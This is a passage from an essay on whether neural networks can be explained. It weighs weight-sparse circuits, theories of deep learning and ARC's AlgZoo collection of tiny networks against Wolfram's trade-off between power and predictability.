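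The circuits are weaker evidence against Wolfram's trade-off between power and predictability. Closing a quotation is a small task, and refuting the trade-off would require a readable network that performs as well as the best ordinary ones across many tasks. The circuits may also be less informative than they look, a concern reflected in the title of a 2026 post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. A circuit can be easy to follow and do a task by itself even if the complete model does the task differently, so researchers have to check the circuit against the complete model.

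Other researchers argued in 2026 that deep learning will have a scientific theory. Exact formulas already describe how deep linear networks learn, and scaling laws describe the average loss of larger models. A theory built on such results could explain why training works and which patterns networks learn first. But it might not explain how a particular network arrives at a particular answer, just as a theory of evolution doesn't by itself explain how an eye works. Wolfram accepts that large systems can have such regularities. He could therefore be right about many individual networks even if he is wrong about general theories of learning.

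### Whether size is the obstacle

Large language models are hard to explain partly because they have billions of weights. If size were the only problem, researchers should be able to explain very small networks completely. *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, lets researchers test this.

The results so far suggest that even a small network can be hard to explain, since ARC has yet to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection. Anyone could print the weights of such a network and follow a forward pass by hand, so the number of operations can't be the obstacle to understanding it.

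We should be careful about what this implies because ARC's standard is unusually demanding. An estimate based on an explanation must be at least as accurate as the one that sampling gives with the same amount of computation. Sampling a tiny network takes little computation, so the estimate must use little too. A person could have a good idea of how the network works and still be unable to turn it into such an accurate estimate. Structureless errors caused a similar problem for the proofs by Gross and colleagues.

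The other reason is that ARC itself expects explanations to exist. If its conjecture about matching sampling is right, the explanation of a tiny network should be short enough to write down. A tiny network that still had no such explanation after years of work would be evidence against the conjecture, but not proof, because nobody can try every possible explanation and some simple regularities took centuries to find. An explanation of one of AlgZoo's harder networks would show that an apparently unstructured solution can have a mechanism. A proof that no short explanation exists would be the first such proof for a trained network.
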